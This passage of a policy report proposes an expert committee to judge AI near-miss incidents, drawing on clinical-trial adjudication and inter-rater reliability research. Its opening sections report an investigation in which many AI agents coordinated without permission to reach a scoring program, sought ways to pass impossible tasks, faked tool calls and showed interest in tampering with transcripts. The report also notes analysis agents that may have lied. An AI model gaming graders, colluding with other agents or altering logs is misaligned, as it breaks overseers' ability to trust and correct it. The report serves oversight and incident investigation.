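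OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of a message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any removal important to its conclusions.

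The investigators tested whether they had the full record. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI estimated from a larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, in which the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly sampled messages. Any outside reviewer could repeat this test if there is a second record to compare with the first.

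The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught the analysis agents making errors and adopting the perspective of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

The investigators had the AI analysts use the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour to classify their motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. Many had more than one motive, but the scoring program was the main one for about 60%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in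 detail, but they fit the rest of its evidence. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The agents also expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI's program made no such check. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, although all the fakes METR found were small tests. The agents' behaviour therefore depended heavily on how they thought they would be graded, which is a reason to distrust reruns in which an agent can tell it is being watched. The faked calls also support the advice of Pustozerova and colleagues to store logs where agents can't alter them.

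METR could not rerun most of the agents in the attack because about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Reruns could have tested whether the agents would still join the attack if told that nobody would check how they got their answers. Shutting the model down was a sensible precaution, but a developer can keep a dangerous model out of general use and still allow supervised reruns in isolation. GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data should cover the model as well as its logs.

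The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in different circumstances, which someone would have to decide under a near-miss rule. Chance may have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main attack coordinators METR had identified. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended their runs, but it doesn't know what that process was or whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their goals. Even with the model available, a rerun would have had to restore hundreds of agents that were reacting to one another, using transcripts that gave no times for individual actions and most of which had small gaps.

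METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, METR reached an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, includes access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

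## Putting cases to an independent expert committee

METR's investigation at OpenAI covered one break-in, under terms the two organisations agreed for that case. A near-miss rule could produce hundreds of doubtful cases a year, and whoever judged them would need a standing procedure. Many large clinical trials have one. They send deaths and possible heart attacks and strokes to an adjudication committee, a panel of outside experts that classifies events under written rules. The trial's local doctors have usually classified the same events already, so researchers can measure how much difference the committees make.

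### From a possible event to a verdict

In 2011 the Duke Clinical Research Institute wrote such rules, known as a charter, to re-examine a disputed trial called RECORD. The trial had compared the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with two older drugs. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the charter.

The work starts with a search for triggers, which are signs that an event may have occurred. Duke's staff used a program to find every entry in the trial's database that suggested a death, heart attack or stroke, and then read the paper forms by hand. They also used the database's edit history to recover events that local doctors had reported and later deleted. The search was deliberately broad. The committee considered 1,474 suspected heart attacks and confirmed 137, according to *Results of a reevaluation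 of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013). Other trials also search for events that nobody reported. In *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, for example, committee members and the staff who monitored the trials could add cases.

Staff then assemble a file for each event. For a suspected heart attack, it should contain the hospital's discharge summary, heart tracings and blood results. If something was missing, Duke asked the hospital for it up to twice and then sent the file on as it was. A single reviewer could dismiss a trigger supported only by a coded term in a form. A doctor rechecked a tenth of the triggers that non-doctors had screened.

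Before anyone judges the file, somebody blinds it by removing the patient's identity and every sign of which treatment the patient received. At Duke, blinding also covered the patient's other diabetes drugs, which might have revealed the treatment.

Two doctors, assigned at random, read the file separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. Otherwise, at least three doctors meet and decide by consensus, and a suspected stroke requires a neurologist. In other trials, the committee's chair can break a tie. The charter sets the definitions and the standard of proof in advance. At Duke, the standard was the "preponderance of the evidence" combined with clinical judgement.

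Duke also checked its own work by having at least three doctors re-read a random sample of cases without knowing the first verdict. It drew the sample mostly from early cases, which makes sense if readers are still learning to apply the definitions at that stage. The doctors reversed one of 100 verdicts on heart attacks and strokes, and changed the assigned cause for two of 25 deaths, both among the first ten they checked.

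### Who appoints the members and who pays

The drug's maker commonly pays for the committee, often through a contractor. In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, the firm ACI Clinical appointed the five academic experts and wrote the charter they followed. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes rosiglitazone, paid for Duke's review. No GSK employees sat on the committee, and after commenting on the draft procedures, the company had no further say until the verdicts were final. But GSK supplied the data and blacked out the files itself, and Duke's staff checked them. Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the review, had also received research grants and consulting fees from GSK.

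Trials can tolerate such ties because of the blinding. A doctor who wants rosiglitazone to look safe can't do much to favor it without knowing which patients took it, because being lenient about every case would lower the counts in both groups.

This protection is much weaker in incident reporting, which has no comparison group. Every near miss involves some developer's product, so a committee member who wants to please developers can call every event harmless without knowing which company is involved. An AI committee therefore needs more financial independence than a trial committee.

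### Judging what happened and what would have happened

Clinical trial committees mostly decide what happened. Under RECORD's original definition, a heart attack required a hospital stay, a raised level of certain proteins in the blood, and either typical symptoms or new changes in the heart tracing. A committee member can check a patient's records against that list. A committee reviewing an AI near miss has to judge what would have happened, and no comparable test can show whether the blocked upload of customer files would have caused a leak.

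In most trials, classifying the cause of death is the closest a committee comes to a counterfactual judgement. Saying that heart disease killed a patient who also had cancer normally implies that the patient would have lived longer without the heart disease. Duke's committee doubted only one of the deaths that the original trial had reported. But when Mahaffey and colleagues compared how the two committees had classified the causes of 251 deaths, as cardiovascular, other or unknown, the committees had agreed on only 199, or 79%. Much of the disagreement arose because the committees treated poorly documented cases differently, and a better charter could reduce that. Agreement on near misses may well be even lower.

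The procedure for finding cases, building files and resolving disagreements should therefore work for AI incidents. But the evidence that it produces accurate verdicts is mainly about judging what happened, and there is little evidence that it can accurately judge whether a near miss would have caused harm.

### Whether committees change the results

Researchers test whether a committee matters by calculating a treatment's effect twice, once from the local doctors' verdicts and once from the committee's, and dividing one result by the other. A ratio of 1 means the committee did not change the result.

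Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, which covers 47 trials and 275,078 patients, found a pooled ratio of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). Pogue and colleagues had earlier analysed ten heart trials with 95,038 participants and over 9,000 events, and also found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02). For 15 stroke trials with 69,560 participants, the ratio was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09). Committees evidently seldom change a trial's conclusion, though the three groups of trials may overlap and so shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

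The average may hide an exception. In most of Cochrane's trials, the local doctors didn't know who had received which treatment. In the 12 trials where they did, the result seemed to depend on who chose the cases:

| Local doctors | Who chose the cases | Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Someone independent of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
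| Knew the treatment | The same doctors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

A ratio below 1 means the local doctors' verdicts made the new treatment look better than the committee's did. The committees seem to have corrected some favouritism when they received cases by an independent route, but not when the doctors chose the cases. Each interval includes 1, and two trials are very few, although the difference between the three groups was statistically significant. The pattern is at least plausible, because a committee can't correct a verdict on a case it never receives. An AI developer that selects its own near misses for review is in the same position as the doctors in the last row.

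Agreement also depends on the type of event. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, studied seven trials with 46,691 patients. Novartis sponsored all seven and employs several of the researchers. Depending on the trial, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the deaths that local doctors had attributed to heart disease or stroke, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital stays they had attributed to heart failure. Treatment effects based on the committees' verdicts also matched those based on the local doctors' verdicts less closely for hospital stays (R² of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match) than for deaths (0.80). Both R² values are imprecise because they come from only seven trials.

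Patients were about as likely to die later whether the committees had confirmed or rejected their hospital stays, so a rejected event could be just as useful a warning. Wandel and colleagues note that a committee applying strict criteria can reject an event because the paperwork is incomplete, even when the local doctor was right. A committee judging AI near misses should record the events it rejects and its reasons, because a pattern among them may matter later.

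Agreement on single events can be much worse than the pooled ratios suggest. GLOBAL LEADERS, a large trial in patients with coronary stents (small tubes that hold open arteries of the heart), originally relied on local doctors' reports. In a substudy called GLASSY, a committee re-examined some of the patients' cases and looked for events that the doctors had not reported. It had enough evidence to judge 98.3% of 2,636 possible events, called triggers. It confirmed 88% of the triggers that came from doctors' reports and 87% of the others, so unreported triggers were about as likely to be real events as reported ones.

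The table compares the doctors' verdicts with the committee's. A score of 1 is perfect. The second column, like kappa, corrects for agreement that could arise by chance.

| Event | Accuracy of doctors' reports | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stroke | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Heart attack | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Blood clot in a stent | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The scores in the first column are calculated as if the committee were always correct. This overstates how reliable committees are, since the two in RECORD disagreed on a fifth of the causes of death. But even if the committee was sometimes wrong, scores this low mean that what is recorded for many patients depends on who judged the case.

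### Why the ratio can hold while the count fails

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a drug and another 1,000 a placebo, and 100 patients on the drug and 200 on the placebo have a stroke, so the drug halves the risk. If doctors miss 30% of the strokes in each group, they record 70 and 140. The drug still appears to halve the risk, but the doctors have recorded only 210 of the 300 strokes.

False alarms are different because they make the two arms look more alike. If the doctors also record a stroke in 5% of the patients who didn't have one, the figures become 115 and 180, and the drug appears to cut the risk by only 36%. The pooled ratios suggest that this is rarely a serious problem in real trials.

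With both kinds of error, the total is 295, which is very close to the true number even though it omits 90 real strokes and includes 85 that never happened. A register of AI incidents with the same errors would look accurate, but officials would investigate 85 harmless events without knowing that 90 dangerous ones were missing from the register.

In the 15 stroke trials, the committees hardly changed the treatment effects but reduced the odds of a recorded event by 9%. Pogue and colleagues found almost no change in the number of events, so the committees' effect on event counts varies between studies.

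Incident reporting needs an accurate count of the near misses that would have caused harm, and usually the right verdict on each one. Errors would cancel out in comparisons between developers only if all developers made them at the same rate, which is unlikely when each applies its own standards. So although the finding that committees rarely change trial results is a reasonable argument for saving money on trials, it is a poor argument against having a committee for near misses.

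### The RECORD trial

RECORD ran from 2001 to 2008 with about 4,450 patients. It became important after a 2007 analysis of 42 short studies suggested that rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, increased the risk of heart attacks. RECORD had found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays. But the trial was open-label, meaning the local doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The committee did not know, but it could judge only the cases it received.

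Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed 549 patients' case report forms and found missing events, missing information and verdicts he disagreed with. According to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*, these problems favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. Marciniak told an FDA advisory meeting in July 2010 that he would have rejected the trial's design as "completely inappropriate and biased". His colleague Ellis Unger took the concerns seriously but called the evidence of bias in the verdicts "exploratory" at best. Nancy Geller, a statistician at the meeting, said that re-judging all the forms and events was one of the only ways to get anything out of the trial.

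That September the FDA restricted the drug. New patients could have it only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they couldn't take a similar drug (I.M. Matters, *Rosiglitazone restricted to patients who can't take other drugs*, 2010). The FDA also ordered GSK to commission an independent review of the trial's records. The FDA's Joshua Sharfstein said the purpose was to catch events that "might have not been properly referred to the adjudication committee" (quoted in MDedge).

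Duke could not get much of the evidence. It sent hospitals 197 requests for more information and got new data from 42. Some research groups had disbanded, and some countries' rules prevented access to records. Its doctors considered the information insufficient in 35% of the events they reviewed, and in more than half of the deaths.

The hazard ratio in the table below compares the rate of events on rosiglitazone with the rate on the older drugs. A figure below 1 means the rate was lower on rosiglitazone.

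| | Original committee | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes | 131 | 184 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 120 | 128 |
| Patients with a stroke | 109 | 113 |
| Hazard ratio for any of these | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |

The number of deaths in the first row rose by 40%, but the hazard ratio hardly changed because the rise was similar in both arms, from 60 to 88 deaths on rosiglitazone and from 71 to 96 on the older drugs. Most of the extra deaths were already known but had been classified differently. If a patient with cancer had died and the file contained no recent details, the original committee tended to blame the cancer, while Duke tended to record the cause as unknown. Both analyses counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so this difference in handling missing information changed the count more than Duke's search for new events did.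 When Duke applied newer FDA definitions, which don't require a hospital stay, it added only 14 heart attacks and four strokes.

The result didn't prove that the drug was safe for the heart. For heart attacks alone, the data were compatible with anything from a 20% lower risk to a 59% higher one.

FDA reviewers mostly praised the work when advisers met again in June 2013. Preston Dunnmon called it "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. Marciniak still objected that GSK might have given Duke incomplete data and argued that the FDA should have sent the data itself, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013). He also distrusted Duke because it depends on money from drug companies.

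His own review had a flaw too. It may not have been properly blinded, and a sceptic's unblinded reading is no more reliable than a company's. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes a reviewer who pointed out that Marciniak seemed to have blacked out the files himself before judging them, so he could have known which patients took the drug.

Duke's review answered part of Marciniak's case. It found few extra heart attacks and strokes, and no evidence of systematic bias in how the trial had processed the events that hospitals reported. It could not find events that the hospitals had never recorded, which is where an open-label trial is most vulnerable. The FDA's reviewers acknowledged this limit, writing that no analytical rigour could "compensate for a weak trial design".

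In November 2013 the FDA lifted the restrictions on prescribing Avandia, saying its concern was "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). It ended the remaining risk programme in December 2015, having found no relevant new safety information (FDA, 2015). American prescriptions for the drug had already fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

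### A committee for AI near misses

No AI reporting law yet requires a committee of this kind. The design below borrows what worked in trials, with changes where that approach wouldn't suit AI near misses. Its numbers are only starting points.

The committee needs its own staff to find cases by searching the developer's logs for triggers such as blocked requests, refused permissions, alerts from safety monitors, edited log files and runs that a person stopped. They should also see events that someone in the company reported and later withdrew. Since agents may set off thousands of harmless alerts, one trained screener could dismiss the obviously harmless ones, and a second person could recheck a tenth of those dismissals. Reviewing the remaining cases would still take a lot of staff time. If two readers each spent three hours on each of 500 cases a year, they would need 3,000 hours, or nearly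 two full-time specialists, not counting panel meetings or the time engineers spend rerunning agents.

**Members.** A regulator should appoint a pool of perhaps 20 people for fixed terms, and pay them from a levy on all developers so that their fees don't depend on their verdicts or on any one company. Each case needs one member who understands AI agents and another who knows the setting where the harm would have occurred. A panel on the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, for example, should include someone who has worked in a visa office, just as a panel on a suspected stroke needs a neurologist. Nobody should judge a company if they work there, worked there recently or own shares in it. A ban on all past ties to the industry would probably leave too few candidates.

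The case file should begin with one precisely worded counterfactual question, which the staff write before anyone sees the results of any reruns. It should then include the agent's records, the results of any reruns, evidence about the remaining barriers and statements from outsiders such as the website's owner. It should also list everything the staff requested but didn't get.

The developer's verdict should stay out of the file until both readers have given theirs. Of the 15 stroke trials, only six clearly hid the local doctors' verdicts from the committee. The developer should still be able to explain technical points, because outsiders will misread some logs, but its explanation should not judge severity, for example by calling the near miss "minor".

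Readers should give a range for the chance of harm, with reasons. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10% and applies to the upper end of the range. If one reader says 2% to 8% and the other says 5% to 20%, they disagree about whether the event is reportable, and the case goes to a panel of three. The charter also needs a rule for events with too little evidence to judge, since that choice changed the count so much in RECORD. Treating such events as harmless would reward developers for keeping poor logs. It would be better to make them reportable but count them separately, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for evidence of danger. Trials customarily use two readers, but judging whether a near miss would have caused harm is harder and may need more.

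**Blinding.** Where possible, readers should not know which company or model is involved, and the committee's staff should do the redacting, unlike in RECORD. This can keep a reader from punishing a company they dislike or trusting one with a good reputation, though not from being lenient to everyone. Blinding will often fail, because the names of tools, the style of an agent's writing or a news story may reveal the developer. Nobody could have disguised the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Some details, such as the software surrounding the model, may also be too important to remove. The committee can test its blinding by asking readers to guess the company after they give their verdict. If five companies supply equal numbers of cases and readers guess correctly much more than 20% of the time, the redaction isn't working.

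The review of RECORD took more than three years from the FDA's order to its decision to lift the restrictions, and much of the evidence was gone before the review started. A committee on AI near misses should not hold up the developer's first report of the facts. It could aim to decide urgent cases within two weeks of that report and others within 60 days. Until it decides, officials should treat the event as reportable, so that the developer gains nothing from delay.

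**Secrecy.** The files will contain personal data, trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws, so members must keep them confidential. The regulator should publish the verdicts itself, because a notice on a company's website can go unnoticed. GSK posted a summary of Duke's findings on its website in October 2012, but according to *Report on the RECORD Trial Released* (Husten, 2013), few people knew about it until a news article appeared the following May. Each published verdict should include the range, the main reasons and any dissent, along with the number of cases the committee rejected. The regulator could withhold the details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

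The regulator should also keep the complete files. Under Duke's charter, the files went back to GSK for archiving after the review, which left the evidence with the company whose product had been reviewed.

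## Measuring whether judges agree

The two committees that judged deaths in the RECORD trial disagreed on the cause of about a fifth of them. Developers and the public will want to know how much a committee's verdicts on AI near misses depend on who reads the file. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, is misleading when nearly all events are harmless.

### Agreement beyond chance

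Suppose two judges read the files on 100 blocked agent actions and decide whether each would have caused harm.

| | Second judge: harm | Second judge: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: harm | 5 | 5 |
| First judge: no harm | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90% of the events. But each judge says "no harm" 90 times, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would say "no harm" in 90% × 90% = 81% of events and "harm" in 10% × 10% = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining 18% the judges achieve:

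kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial, although these labels are only a convention.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ even more in practice. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), pairs of family doctors looked for avoidable harm in the same prisoners' medical records. The doctors agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. They found harm so rarely that random verdicts with the same rate of harm would have agreed about 92% of the time.

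Kappa also needs many cases to be precise. With 100 events, a kappa of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.73. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks in AI applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may have agreed no more than they would by chance.

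A low kappa doesn't always mean the judges are poor. If the two judges had both said "harm" in 45 events and "no harm" in 45, and had disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "harm" in five, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. Comparing two panels' kappas is unfair if dangerous events make up a much larger share of one panel's cases. A committee should publish all four numbers in the table as well as kappa. In the original example, a regulator could see from those numbers that the judges agreed on only five of the 15 events that either called harmful, which is probably what the regulator most needs to know.

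### Would the patient have lived?

The closest evidence on near-miss judgements comes from studies that ask doctors whether a patient who died would have lived with better care. These cases are the reverse of a near miss, because the harm has happened and the doctor imagines a barrier that worked, but both kinds of judgement are about an outcome that nobody observed.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published the best-known of these studies, *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, in 2001. They examined 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, excluding patients admitted only for comfort care. Trained physicians, usually more than one per death, read the case notes and produced 383 reviews. They rated on a five-point scale whether better care would have prevented the death, and estimated the probability as a percentage. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says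 IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians considered 22.7% of the deaths preventable with optimal care, but only 6% "probably or definitely" so. Earlier studies had found similar figures.

Many of the patients who might have survived their hospital stay were already close to death. After allowing for prognosis and for inconsistency in the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health.

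The fall from 6% to 0.5% came partly from the statistical correction and partly from changing the question from whether the patient "would have left hospital alive" to whether the patient "would have been well three months later". This is another reason to specify the time limit in a near-miss question.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed the 111 deaths together with 191 from hospitals in England and Wales. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases. For a single review it was 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American, so about three quarters of the variation was noise. Some reviewers were harsher than others, but most of the noise came from less predictable disagreements about particular cases.

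Noise also inflates the number of cases that look serious. In the British data, about 9% of individual reviews called a death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the noise statistically, less than 1% of deaths met that standard. When few cases belong near the top of a scale, random errors move more cases above a high threshold than below it. Suppose 100 blocked uploads each deserve an estimate of 5%, but a single reader's estimates vary so much that one in ten is above 10%. With a 10% reporting threshold, the developer would have to report ten uploads when it should report none.

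A reviewer's "20%" also may not mean a one-in-five chance. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues accept that doctors can roughly rank cases, but found no good evidence that the percentages match true probabilities. They call trying to estimate those probabilities "a hubristic endeavour" and would instead ask reviewers how good the care was.

For near misses this would go too far, because a reporting threshold needs some estimate of risk. But their objection applies directly to a 10% threshold. Readers can probably judge which of two near misses came closer to harm more reliably than whether either passed 10%. Where investigators have rerun the agent, readers should start from the measured rate. For other events, they could compare the file with reference cases that have rates measured from reruns.

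Experience may not make judges more consistent. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 physicians to decide whether medical care or the underlying disease had caused each of 319 poor outcomes. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. One physician blamed medical care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%, and in no case did all 30 blame it. Neither years in practice nor experience reviewing cases explained the differences.

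Some of the disagreement seems to come from having to judge what would have happened otherwise. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same deaths twice. Its reliability was good on whether medical care had injured the patient, but only fair on whether anyone could have prevented the injury. The sample was small, but a near-miss committee modelled on clinical trial committees could well have the same weakness.

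Judges might agree more if the question were worded better. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, a systematic review, found kappas from 0.23 to 0.95 for judgements of whether a harm was preventable. The average was 0.82 in studies that asked whether a reasonable change to a process would prevent the harm from recurring, and 0.54 in those that asked whether staff had followed guidelines. The studies used different cases, so the choice of question may not explain the gap.

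### Scoring what an error could have done

Medication errors are closer still to AI near misses, because staff often catch them before they do harm. In *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, Dean and Barber (1999) asked 30 health professionals from four British hospitals to score the potential harm of 50 errors, from 0 for no effect to 10 for death. The judges did not need to know what had happened to the patients. Dean and Barber found that the average score of four judges was reliable enough to use, with a reliability coefficient just over 0.8. The judges' professions made no difference to reliability.

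This is much better than the results for preventable deaths, but AI committees shouldn't expect to match it. Pharmacists and doctors know a good deal about what an overdose of a common drug does, while knowledge about AI agents is recent and changes with each model. Reliability also depends on the mix of cases. Judges will find it easier to rank errors that range from trivial to fatal than errors that all look moderately worrying. A committee will mostly see the second kind once its staff have dismissed the obviously harmless events.

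Hospitals more often sort incidents into categories. The NCC MERP index, a standard American scheme for medication errors, has nine categories, ranging from circumstances that could cause an error to an error that contributed to a death. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a kappa of 0.61 among 101 users of a medication error database who classified 27 scenarios. Some users had a paper or computerized flow chart as well as the index, but this made no difference. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74.

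Merging two categories stops disagreements between them from counting, without changing any judge's opinion. That is harmless if the distinction doesn't matter, but a reporting rule depends on the boundary between events that a developer must report and events that it need not. Kappa can be high across the whole scale even when judges mostly disagree at that boundary, so the committee should measure agreement there separately.

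Revising a harm scale may change where raters disagree without improving their agreement overall. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) tested two versions of a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality on managers who handle safety reports. Kappa was 0.51 for the original and 0.47 for the revision. Users of the original confused temporary harm with injuries that only required extra treatment, and users of the revision had trouble separating moderate harm from mild or severe harm. With either version, fewer than 60% of managers chose the same score in three of the nine scenarios. More experienced raters did somewhat better on the revised scale, with a kappa of 0.58. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses used the revised scale with a kappa of only 0.21.

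These two scales mostly grade harm that has already reached a patient. If trained staff disagree this much about the severity of an injury in a written scenario, they are unlikely to agree more about an injury that never happened.

### How many judges are enough

Averaging several judges' scores cancels out some of the noise. In 1910 the British psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for how much. If one judge's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is:

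R = *k*r / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.3, four judges reach 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. Nine judges fall just short of 0.8, and it takes ten to pass it.

| Reliability of one judge | Two judges | Four judges | Ten judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (close to the preventable-death reviews) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 (roughly what Dean and Barber's result implies) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 4 |

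If near misses are as hard to judge as preventable deaths, the two readers typically used in clinical trials will still produce a score that is mostly noise. Ten readers would be expensive. If each spent three hours per file, 500 cases a year would take 15,000 hours, about the work of nine full-time specialists.

It takes less work to give every case two readers and add more when either estimate is near the threshold. An event that both readers put below 1% rarely needs another eight opinions, but the committee should still send a random sample of such cases to ten readers to check whether the cases were as clear as they seemed.

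The committee still needs more readers even if it lets them discuss cases. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite a 2000 study, which Hofer also worked on, that found discussion between reviewers did not improve reliability. Two readers who discuss a case may well end up agreeing, but another pair could agree on a different answer. The committee should therefore calculate agreement from the estimates that readers record before any meeting.

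Comparing whole companies takes fewer readers per case, because errors also average out over many cases. But readers then have to be assigned to cases more or less at random. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out that this rules out having only a hospital's own staff review its deaths. If each AI developer's employees score only their own company's near misses, nobody can tell whether a low average score means safer agents or more lenient employees.

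### What judges should see

How an event ended may also sway judges. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, using 112 anaesthetists and 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. Each anaesthetist saw one version and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

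The care was the same in both versions, but changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. This tendency to judge a decision by its result is called outcome bias. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a similar finding among pilots who judged decisions in simulated flights.

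Near misses end well or fairly well, so outcome bias will usually make judges too lenient. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley had students and NASA staff and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly higher in both cases than after a failure.

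In further experiments, people who learned of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who had not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. So they did not seem to be treating the near miss as evidence that the system was safer than it looked, though a string of narrow escapes can be such evidence. This difference between feeling and estimate is a reason to ask judges for a probability before asking how serious the event was.

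The description of an event can also push judges in the other direction. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as one that almost happened. "The filter successfully blocked the upload" and "only the filter stopped the upload" describe the same event. The committee's staff should avoid both wordings and could write that the agent sent the upload at 14:02 and the filter rejected it.

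The most direct protection is to hide how each event ended. The staff could cut off each file just before the barrier acted and ask readers for the chance of harm if the barrier fails. They could also mix in some events in which a barrier did fail, cut off at the same point, so that readers can't assume everything ended well.

Hiding the ending may also hide good evidence. If the website was offline that afternoon, for example, the upload could not have leaked anything. The first step of Pearl's method requires the analyst to use such facts. Readers should give an estimate from the shortened file, then see the rest and revise the estimate only if they can name a new fact, other than the absence of harm, that justifies the change.

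### Agreement and accuracy

Kappa and the Spearman–Brown formula measure only consistency, so they can't detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose ten readers independently conclude that the upload was harmless because they all believe a second filter was running behind the first. If an engineer had switched that filter off a week earlier, all ten would be wrong despite agreeing perfectly. Similarly, a simulator with an unrealistic fixed reaction time can give consistent but wrong results.

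Experts can share an attitude as well as a factual mistake. A critique of Hayward and Hofer in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), argued that most doctors disliked the published estimates of deaths from medical error, so many of the reviewers probably wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that the problem was smaller. The critique offers no direct evidence and concedes that the reviewers' figure of 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study. If the reviewers did share this bias, adding more doctors would have made the result more precise but no more accurate.

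Employees of one developer may share attitudes. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA catalogued near misses better in periods when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. Agreement within a company may therefore partly reflect a shared understanding of what management wants to hear. A committee should compare verdicts across groups, such as former industry engineers, academics, and people who work where the harm would have occurred. If the members of each group agree with one another but the groups disagree, at least one group has a shared bias.

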